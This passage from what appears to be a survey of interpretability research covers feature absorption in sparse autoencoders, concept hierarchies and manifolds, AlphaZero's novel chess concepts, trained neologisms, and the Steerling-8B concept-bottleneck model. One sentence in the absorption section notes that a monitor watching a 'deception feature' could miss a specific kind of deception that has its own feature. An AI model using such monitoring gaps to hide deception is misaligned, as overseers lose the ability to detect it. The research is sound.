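The broad contrast is twice as strong as the narrow one, so it accounts for more of the variation among word vectors based on these associations. Nava and Wyart proved that contrasts appear in this order, from broad to narrow, in any complete tree with two branches at each fork, if association is positive and falls with distance. They found the same order in word2vec, a simple method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B. Vectors computed from their formula alone also reproduced the near-right angles between parents and children. A language model may therefore develop this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchy, though this doesn't show whether the model uses the geometry.

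### Moving Paris to Germany

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) edited activations to test whether models use such relations. They studied the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models, with hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a model's activation for a thing, such as Paris, to its activation for the parent, France. Running the map in reverse gave a direction for "part of France". They fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

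For the prompt "Paris is part of", the edit subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. It succeeded if Germany became more likely than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75 percent of the time and edits succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent for random changes of the same size. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified 80 percent of parents, but only 12 percent of edits succeeded. The information was present in that model, but changing it in this way had little effect on the output.

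The readings were also sometimes inconsistent across levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but at the next level they placed it among the fish. A reasoner using a written taxonomy that put cetaceans under mammals couldn't make this mistake. Because each level has its own map, the inconsistency could come from the method rather than the model. Sakata and colleagues found that editing only the direct parent could change predictions about higher ancestors to match, which suggests that the levels are connected, but the success of these edits varied between models and domains.

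### Absorption

Park and Sakata and their colleagues started from categories that people had written down. SAEs find features without such a list, but their training can leave a general feature inactive when a more specific one is active. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this absorption.

The main example is the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for this word is their sum. As with "chess and cooking", the sparsity penalty is lower for a single feature that points along the sum, because it needs one score of √2 (about 1.41) instead of two scores of 1, which total 2. The SAE therefore builds "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and switches off the general "starts with S" feature for that word.

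Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they appeared independently. When they made one specific direction appear only together with a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general direction stopped responding whenever the specific direction was present.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model for the first letters of words. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but for "short" it was inactive and a feature for the word itself was active instead. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other feature. Switching it off had no significant effect when the team first removed the part of it that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, so the "short" feature was carrying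 the information about the letter.

They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by others, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. General features may return in larger SAEs, as the theory of atomic features predicts, but a label such as "starts with S" doesn't show which exceptions the feature still has. Someone who monitors a deception feature could therefore miss a specific kind of deception that has its own feature.

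### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Features can fail to form a hierarchy in ways other than absorption. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) proposed seven requirements for a hierarchy and a way to measure each one in networks that process images. In such a hierarchy, a parent is a general feature, such as tennis, and a child is a more specific one, such as tennis racket.

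| Requirement | What it means | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can understand each feature | How similar the images that activate the feature are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | The children of one parent belong together | How similar the children's top images are |
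| Activation implication | An active child comes with an active parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | How often this is true when both are active |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Parent and children grow stronger together | Correlation between the parent's score and its strongest child's |

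As a check, they applied the first three measures to the hierarchy of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The child was more specific than its parent in 94 percent of the links, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, so these measures agree well with this hand-built taxonomy.

They then compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,140 features, on representations from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. For five of the types, they built the hierarchy afterward by linking two features if the more general one was active in at least 90 percent of the cases where the other was, with strong activations counting for more. The sixth, H-SAE, has a hierarchy built into its design.

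| Type | How it differs | Features in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 64 highest scores | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | Penalizes some groups of features more than others | 974 | 3 |
| ArchMSAE | Trains small dictionaries inside larger ones | 1,012 | 2 |
| ActMSAE | Trains with several limits on active features at once | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | Picks features one by one to explain what is left | 0 | 0 |
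| H-SAE | Gives each general feature its own small SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible groups, in which children were mostly more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. But parents were often active without any of their children, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. EWG-SAE did no better. ArchMSAE had less absorption, but its features were mostly general, with no clear difference between parents and children. MP-SAE produced no hierarchy, probably because it rarely activates similar features together.

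ActMSAE did best overall and was the only type with a substantial third level. However, about 1,700 of its features overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the images that activated either feature activated both. Much of its larger hierarchy may therefore consist of near-duplicates.

The comparison also revealed a milder form of absorption, in which a parent and child are both active but the parent can be weaker when the child is stronger. Every SAE type that produced a hierarchy had many groups in which this happened. The overall pattern was similar for two other image networks, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how SAEs are trained. The 90 percent rule also hides some absorption, because the hierarchy leaves out the link between a parent and child if the parent is inactive for many of the child's images.

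A hierarchy can also score well on these measures and still differ from the one a person would draw. In ActMSAE, a feature for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables below it. WordNet assigns these meanings of "pool" to separate synsets, but CLIP learned from captions in which they share a word. The same SAE grouped angels with birds, probably because of their wings.

### Building the hierarchy in

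*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the H-SAE used in this comparison. Its design is based on the geometry that Park and colleagues described. If "corgi" is "dog" plus a refinement, an SAE can detect "dog" and the refinement separately. A main SAE first picks 32 general features. Each has its own small SAE, which runs only when the general feature is active and adds at most one specific feature, so a feature for corgis could never be active without the one for dogs.

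Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B as the model read Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same number of general features, and showed less absorption on the first-letter test. It was also more consistent across languages. When they compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with the eight strongest for its French translation, an average of 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

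Some of the learned groups look like a taxonomy. A feature for question words, for example, had "what", "where" and "who" below it. Other groups are looser. A feature for airports had features below it for US airports, the word "airport" and the size of airports, and a feature for the San Francisco Bay Area had one for Stanford. The size of an airport is not a kind of airport, and Stanford is part of the Bay Area, not a kind of it. SNOMED CT's editors had to separate parts from kinds so that losing a finger would not count as losing a hand, but nothing in the H-SAE's training makes this distinction.

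In Grandien and colleagues' tests on images, the H-SAE's children were almost never more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. These results don't directly contradict those from text, because the material was different and the image version had only 361 general features, compared with thousands in the text versions. Muchane and colleagues relied on examples to show that the hierarchy was meaningful and did not measure whether children were more specific than their parents. An H-SAE's design allows a child to be active only when its parent is, so this pattern is no evidence that the child's concept falls under the parent's.

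### Concepts that form curves

Some relations don't fit into a taxonomy. A taxonomy can list Wednesday and Thursday as kinds of day, but it can't record that Thursday follows Wednesday or that the week starts again after Sunday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents several concepts of this kind as curved shapes, called manifolds. Its activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colors form a bowl-like surface organized by hue and lightness. Temperatures, ages and years also form smooth shapes, with similar values close together.

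These shapes affect what the model does. When the team moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually. The same was true for naming colors and describing temperatures.

Curves are hard to describe with a method that looks for separate directions. Suppose a network places the twelve months around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Two coordinates can locate any month, but no single direction can represent the month of the year. The point halfway between January and July is (0, 0), which is not a month. An SAE could describe the circle compactly by using the same few features for every month, or it could give each stretch of the circle its own feature.

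The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama did something in between. They spread each shape over many partly overlapping features, using far more features than the shape had dimensions. In the representation of years, many features responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting one of the last-digit features would see a rule about digits and could easily miss that it belongs to a representation of time.

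This could also help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds find different features. There are many equally good ways to cut a circle into arcs, so two runs may cut it in different places. It could explain some steering failures too, because raising the score of one feature moves the activation in a straight line, away from the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the shapes by sorting features into groups. They tested this on nine features, three each for days, colors and temperature. Patterns of activity showed which features belonged together, since features for the same shape tend to be active either together or on different inputs. The directions of the features did not show this. Applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, color and political bias, as well as one nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.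 They call this grouping a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups, and they call for new methods that look for curved shapes directly.

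## AlphaZero: learned chess concepts that experts lacked

A comparison with WordNet can only reveal categories that people have already written down, but a network that outperforms people may also rely on categories they lack. Chess is a good place to look for these because experts have been naming its ideas for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play far better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations.

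### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for concepts that people have. They scored positions from 100,000 recorded games on concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), mostly using Stockfish, a conventional chess program, or their own code. They then trained linear probes, like those used on Othello networks, to predict the scores from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and at many stages of training.

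The probes could read many of these concepts. For many, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. The network's estimate of who was winning depended on material (the value of each side's pieces) before it depended much on king safety or mobility. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from step 32,000 handled material well and that the version from step 64,000 improved on it mainly in king safety. Because his judgments agree with the measurements, it is less likely that the measurements reflect information the network never uses.

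For many concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, and most of the patterns another method found in later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different network that plays at grandmaster level. That network's early layers encode concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy, but its deeper layers encode them with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy. The deeper layers might contain concepts that people lack, or they might just be turning a finished assessment into a move.

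Separate training runs can also produce networks that favor different moves. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Of four AlphaZero networks trained from different random starting points, two favored one reply and two favored the other, each giving its preferred reply a probability between 86 and 93 percent.

### Turning a plan into a vector

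In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's plans to find concepts that experts lack. The program's search explores many lines of play from a position and picks the one it rates highest. If a concept such as active pieces explains that choice, it should be more strongly present in the chosen line than in the rejected ones.

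The team represented a concept as a vector v and measured its presence in a position by the dot product of v with the network's activation. They looked for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ that satisfies

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every move t

where zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation after t moves of a rejected one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in v, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small sets most of the numbers to zero, which removes information the concept doesn't need. This is a convex optimization problem, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its neighbors. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the two sides must also differ by some minimum amount.

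For example, suppose each activation has three numbers and the minimum difference is 1.

| After move | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 2) |

The first number is 2 higher on the chosen line both times. The second is higher once and lower once, and the third never differs. The best solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two numbers zero weight and produces a difference of exactly 1 after each move.

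AlphaZero's activations had thousands of numbers. The team also compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves, which made v less likely to mix several concepts. For plans meant to prevent something, the team reversed the inequality.

### Filtering the candidates

Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To favor advanced concepts, the team started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, then applied two filters.

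The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, other positions where the same inequalities hold. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that matched the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the best moves. The team trained it to copy the final version's choices on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes, but they also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit came from generally useful practice. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

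The second filter measured novelty. The team found the main directions in AlphaZero's activations for two sets of positions, one from its own games and one from grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from grandmasters' games, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters. Passing is evidence that a concept is rare in recorded human play, but some players may know the idea and seldom use it.

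### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The team didn't tell them which concept a puzzle belonged to or describe the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

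| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying and 47 percent afterward. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The total gain was 11 puzzles, an average of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But given the total gain and the number of concepts on which performance rose or fell, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than they suggest.

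Schut and colleagues also describe no control group of players. They compared the networks with students trained on random positions, but compared the grandmasters' scores only with their own earlier scores. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to expect strange moves in these puzzles rather than the specific concepts. The team acknowledges this possibility but thinks it less likely for top players, who routinely look for unusual ideas. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to test it. The team assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with so few per concept, one test could still have been easier by chance. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

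### Using a concept without defining it

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could advance to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defenses around Black's king. White can then get the better position by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

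A second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common. Their best description of the concept is using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

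People often learn to use a distinction they can't define. Native speakers of English say "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few can state the rule. The chess concept isn't readable, but an inspector can still use its vector to score any line of play and so find more examples. The team also found that it is connected to the known concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces.

Without a definition of the concept, it is hard to check what a player has learned. One player might conclude from the examples that a quiet move should come before an attack, and another that losing the queen matters less than it seems. Both could do better on the new puzzles without having learned AlphaZero's concept. To tell what each player had learned, researchers would need positions where these rules lead to different moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and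 see AlphaZero's replies, which could also show why a tempting plan fails.

There is also little evidence that the new concepts cause AlphaZero's choices. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that amplifying a concept vector could change AlphaZero's moves, but the test used themes that people had already labeled.

Chess may not be typical of other subjects. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an advanced AI is unlikely to develop a strange concept of a dog, since there may be no better way to recognize dogs than by the features people use. It predicts much more divergence in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their concepts with better ones, and in concepts invented for a particular purpose, such as those of chess.

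### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people need new words for concepts like these. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts. A word lets people refer to a complicated concept without repeating a paragraph of explanation, and they can combine it with other words. A useful word is general enough to apply often but specific enough to be informative.

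Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think new words would protect researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a value in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment. This resembles McDermott's advice to replace a program's suggestive symbols with meaningless ones.

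They answer the objection that the gap will close as models improve by arguing that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen it. AlphaZero offers some support, because its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's at first during training, then less like it. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They reply that biologists have mapped every connection in a tiny worm's nervous system, and that this was not enough to understand it.

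The most serious objection to coining new words is that a long description in existing words can express any new concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible, but argue that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use or combine. That is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker claim than their title, which implies that understanding AI is impossible without new words. The grandmasters also made some progress without a name for AlphaZero's concept. A name would have made the concept easier to discuss, but would not have explained what the examples had in common.

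### Training a word into a language model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also propose a way to teach a model new words. They add a vector for the new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that vector. In one experiment, Google's model Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The team trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so that it would mean "good" by Gemma's scoring. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the team asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones, which included a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe.

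A larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model could explain its new words. The team trained words for seven concepts into a small Gemma model, then asked it for synonyms and questioned it about each word. Another model, Gemini, turned the answers into a description. The team tested each synonym and description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each one moved Gemma's answers from its usual ones (0 percent) toward the training examples (100 percent).

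| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, but a description can have the right effect on one measure and still misstate the concept. The description for wrong answers, for example, called for output such as a random word or string of characters. That certainly produces wrong answers, but the word's training examples were ordinary incorrect answers.

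In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. No dictionary records this meaning of "lack", so an inspector who reads a model's words in their ordinary sense could miss it.

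A new word may not be worth training for a concept that English already covers. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words with plain instructions on the open model Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8 percent. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2 percent and the instruction 85.7 percent. Using both new words together reduced the effect on child-friendliness to 23.4 percent, which counts against the claim that new words combine well. A later method, *Concept Tokens* (2026), trains a new word on written definitions of a concept, so it can't be used for a concept that nobody can define.

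Hewitt and colleagues came closer to such a concept with a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. No English word means this. The small model succeeded 67 percent of the time with the new word, and 28 percent with examples in the prompt instead. About 63 percent of its answers with the word were also short, so brevity may be part of the word's meaning for the model. But it can't be the whole meaning. When the team asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4 percent were short, yet the new words still produced probable answers more than twice as often as examples did.

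## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to predict through named concepts

The previous section described adding new words to models that had already formed their own concepts. Developers can also start with concept names that people understand and train a network to use them. In 2020, Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck, a design in which a network scores its input for each concept on a list and computes its prediction from those scores. A network that identifies birds might score a photograph for "red breast", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet", then compute a weighted sum of the scores for each species. If it gives a robin a high score for "webbed feet", a user can lower that score and see whether the prediction changes.

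In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. The bottleneck has 33,732 named concepts, far more than earlier ones had. This makes the model a good test of whether developers can build a readable ontology into a language model and what they give up by doing so.

### When a score carries more than its name says

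A network with a concept bottleneck is trained on labels for both the concepts and the final answer. It may get more answers right if a concept's score also carries information that the concept's name doesn't mention, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, give the example of a score for "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose the score is 0.8 for reports on men's football and 0.9 for reports on women's. Both scores correctly indicate sport, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the reports apart. An inspector who edits the score will see exactly the effect that the network's weights imply, but wouldn't expect from the name that this effect involves gender.

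Leakage can make the names irrelevant. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", as concepts. In another test, they used terms from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85 percent with both lists on photographs from 100 categories.

They traced the problem to a design that many recent image classifiers share. One layer computes the concept scores by multiplying and adding, and the next layer computes the answer from those scores in the same way. The two steps are equivalent to one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6, so training can find good weights whatever the scores are called. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by setting negative numbers to zero while the network computes the scores. They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring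 whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or many weakly. Both methods make it harder to use an irrelevant list unnoticed, but neither ensures that a score reflects only the concept it is named after.

Some designers recover lost accuracy by giving the network extra, unnamed channels. Tapli and colleagues object that part of the prediction then no longer depends on concepts people can understand. Steerling-8B has two such channels.

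### From 500 million tags to 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs describes itself as a "product-focused research company". It serves Steerling-8B through Clarity, a product it introduced in June 2026, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the model as readable. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from the company's own staff, though they openly report several failures in their technical report.

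The team fixed its list of concepts, called Atlas, before training the model. One motive was that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds produce different features, whereas a list chosen in advance stays the same in every training run. The team made the list in five steps:

1. They divided 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic texts, mathematics and code, into 44 million short passages.
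2. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged each passage for features such as topic, purpose and tone. A passage about finding rare Pokémon received tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "random-generation". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. A clustering program sorted the distinct tags into 80,000 groups by similarity of meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together.
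4. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group fitted together, and the team discarded about 17,000 groups with low ratings.
5. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. The team then merged near-duplicates until few were left.

About 126 of the 33,732 concepts came instead from fixed lists covering tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment. Labels for groups of people can be contentious, as they were in ImageNet. Finally, the team trained a smaller model to apply all the labels and used it to annotate 11 billion passages.

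The team placed the concepts in the Library of Congress Classification, which American libraries use to arrange books by subject. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of its 6,517 headings. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15 percent each, and medicine for 8 percent. These shares reflect the documents the team sampled, not how finely each field can be divided. The classification isn't used in training. The model learns a flat list of concepts, in which nothing makes "dropout regularization in recurrent networks" imply "machine learning". Library headings also group books by subject, which doesn't always reflect what kind of thing each book is about. A book on engines belongs under transport, for example, although an engine is not a kind of transport.

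Mistral also rated how well the labels fit the passages on a scale from 1 to 5, and the labels that the smaller model applied to new passages averaged 2.94. The team counted a 2 as a success, although its instructions to Mistral define a 2 as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. People who rated small samples from the earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's, so Mistral was not obviously lenient. But Mistral also wrote the tags, vetted the groups and named them, so any peculiarity in how it classifies text could affect every step.

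### Asking people about the names

A language model can write a fluent name for a group of tags that have little in common, and another language model may accept it. The team therefore tested some of the names on people. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in its passages, measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

For example, if "yeast" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in passages about baking and 0.01 percent of the words in all passages, its lift for baking is 20.

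In the first phase, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names. They suggested names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They found a recognizable concept in 55 percent of cases and rated 27 percent as borderline and 17 percent as incoherent. In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

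| Source of the name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the classification | 2.08 |

The low ratings for the wrong names show that people did not simply approve any plausible name. The Atlas names had their largest lead, about half a point, on concepts with clear word lists, and their lead shrank to 0.22 on the least coherent lists. This suggests that Mistral was naming real patterns in the text.

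The second phase covered about one concept in a thousand, so it supports the naming method but doesn't show that any particular name is accurate. It also tested the names against words from the training passages. The corresponding score inside Steerling-8B may not mean the same thing as the name, depending on how the model learned to use that score.

### One word's score, part by part

Steerling-8B processes text through 32 ordinary layers, which produce an activation called the hidden state for each token. Most language models write from left to right, but this one starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in any order. The concept layer takes the hidden state h and splits it into three parts:

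h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum over the named concepts, with each concept's direction multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose directions the model learned without labels. The third, ε, is the residual, or what the other two leave out. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

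The usual multiplication of the hidden state by a word's vector can be done separately for each part of the hidden state, so each concept makes its own contribution to the word's score. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden state is (1.5, 1) and the vector for "oven" is (2, 1).

| Part | Calculation | Result | Contribution to "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Baking" (named) | 0.8 × (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
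| "Chemistry" (named) | 0.5 × (−0.4, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.9 × (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| Residual | what remains | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Hidden state | sum | (1.5, 1) | 4.0 |

If a user removes "baking" and leaves the other parts unchanged, the score for "oven" falls by exactly 2.0. Madsen and colleagues present this exactness as an advantage over the approximate results of methods that analyze a model after training.

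But the sum is exact by definition, because the residual is whatever makes it balance. If the concept layer had mistakenly scored "baking" at 0, the residual would have been (0.8, 0.9) and "oven" would still have scored 4.0. The sum would balance even if the names were random strings. The split is therefore informative only if training ties the scores to the names and keeps the residual small.

### What training rewards

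The model's main objective is to predict hidden words. Three further losses shape the concept layer:

| Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Concept loss | Scores for named concepts that match the labels on the passage |
| Reconstruction loss | An unnamed part, u, that accounts for whatever the labeled concepts leave out |
| Independence loss | Named and unnamed parts that do not vary together |

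The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a passage as a whole and don't indicate which tokens express the concept. It combines the scores at the passage's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If a concept scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, its combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss is low when the combined score is near 1 for concepts on the passage's list and near 0 for the rest.

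To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels during training. A label is either 0 or 1, so it can't also encode hidden information about gender. At first the model always received the labels. By the end of the main training run it received them half the time, and by the end of a shorter final stage it used only its own scores.

A trial on a smaller model suggests that this precaution matters. The team had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well the words each named direction most favors match the concept's name. The rating climbed to about 3.7 when the team kept supplying labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out. The model predicted text equally well in both cases, so its performance alone would not have shown that the names were less accurate when the labels were phased out.

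In Steerling-8B itself, this rating was 3.77 after the final stage. Madsen and colleagues note that none of the main losses directly rewards a match between a concept's direction and particular words. The final stage added a loss that does, but the score was already 3.73 before that stage, so the added loss explains little of the rating.

The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. In a test on new passages, the labeling model assigned about eight labels to each. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting named concepts. This means that a case where the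 concept is present scores higher than one where it is absent about 96 percent of the time.

None of these measures directly tests for leakage. A direct test would use the named scores to predict something that no label mentions, such as the author's gender, and compare the result with a prediction from the labels alone.

### What the bottleneck costs

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent, ahead of LLaMA 2 (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but behind the other four, which scored between 60.0 and 67.3. Its score was about 10 percent lower than the six models' average of 57.8, although they had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. All seven are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

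The gap was wider between versions of the models trained to follow instructions. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent, while the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4 percent.

These results don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, since the models also differed in training data, compute and, in most cases, the order in which they generate text. The team's scaling experiments are better suited to that because they compared two kinds of language model, one that generates text from left to right and one like Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept layer. For each of several amounts of compute, the team found the model size with the lowest prediction error, then measured how fast that error fell as compute increased.

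| Type of model | Fall in error with ten times the compute, without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 13% | 15% |
| Like Steerling-8B | 11% | 15% |

As the models grew, error fell faster with the concept layer than without it, whereas it would have fallen more slowly if the layer held larger models back more. This doesn't mean that concepts help. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, and the components that handle it took up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with only 4 percent at the size of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues point out that this made the small models perform artificially poorly and the improvement look steeper.

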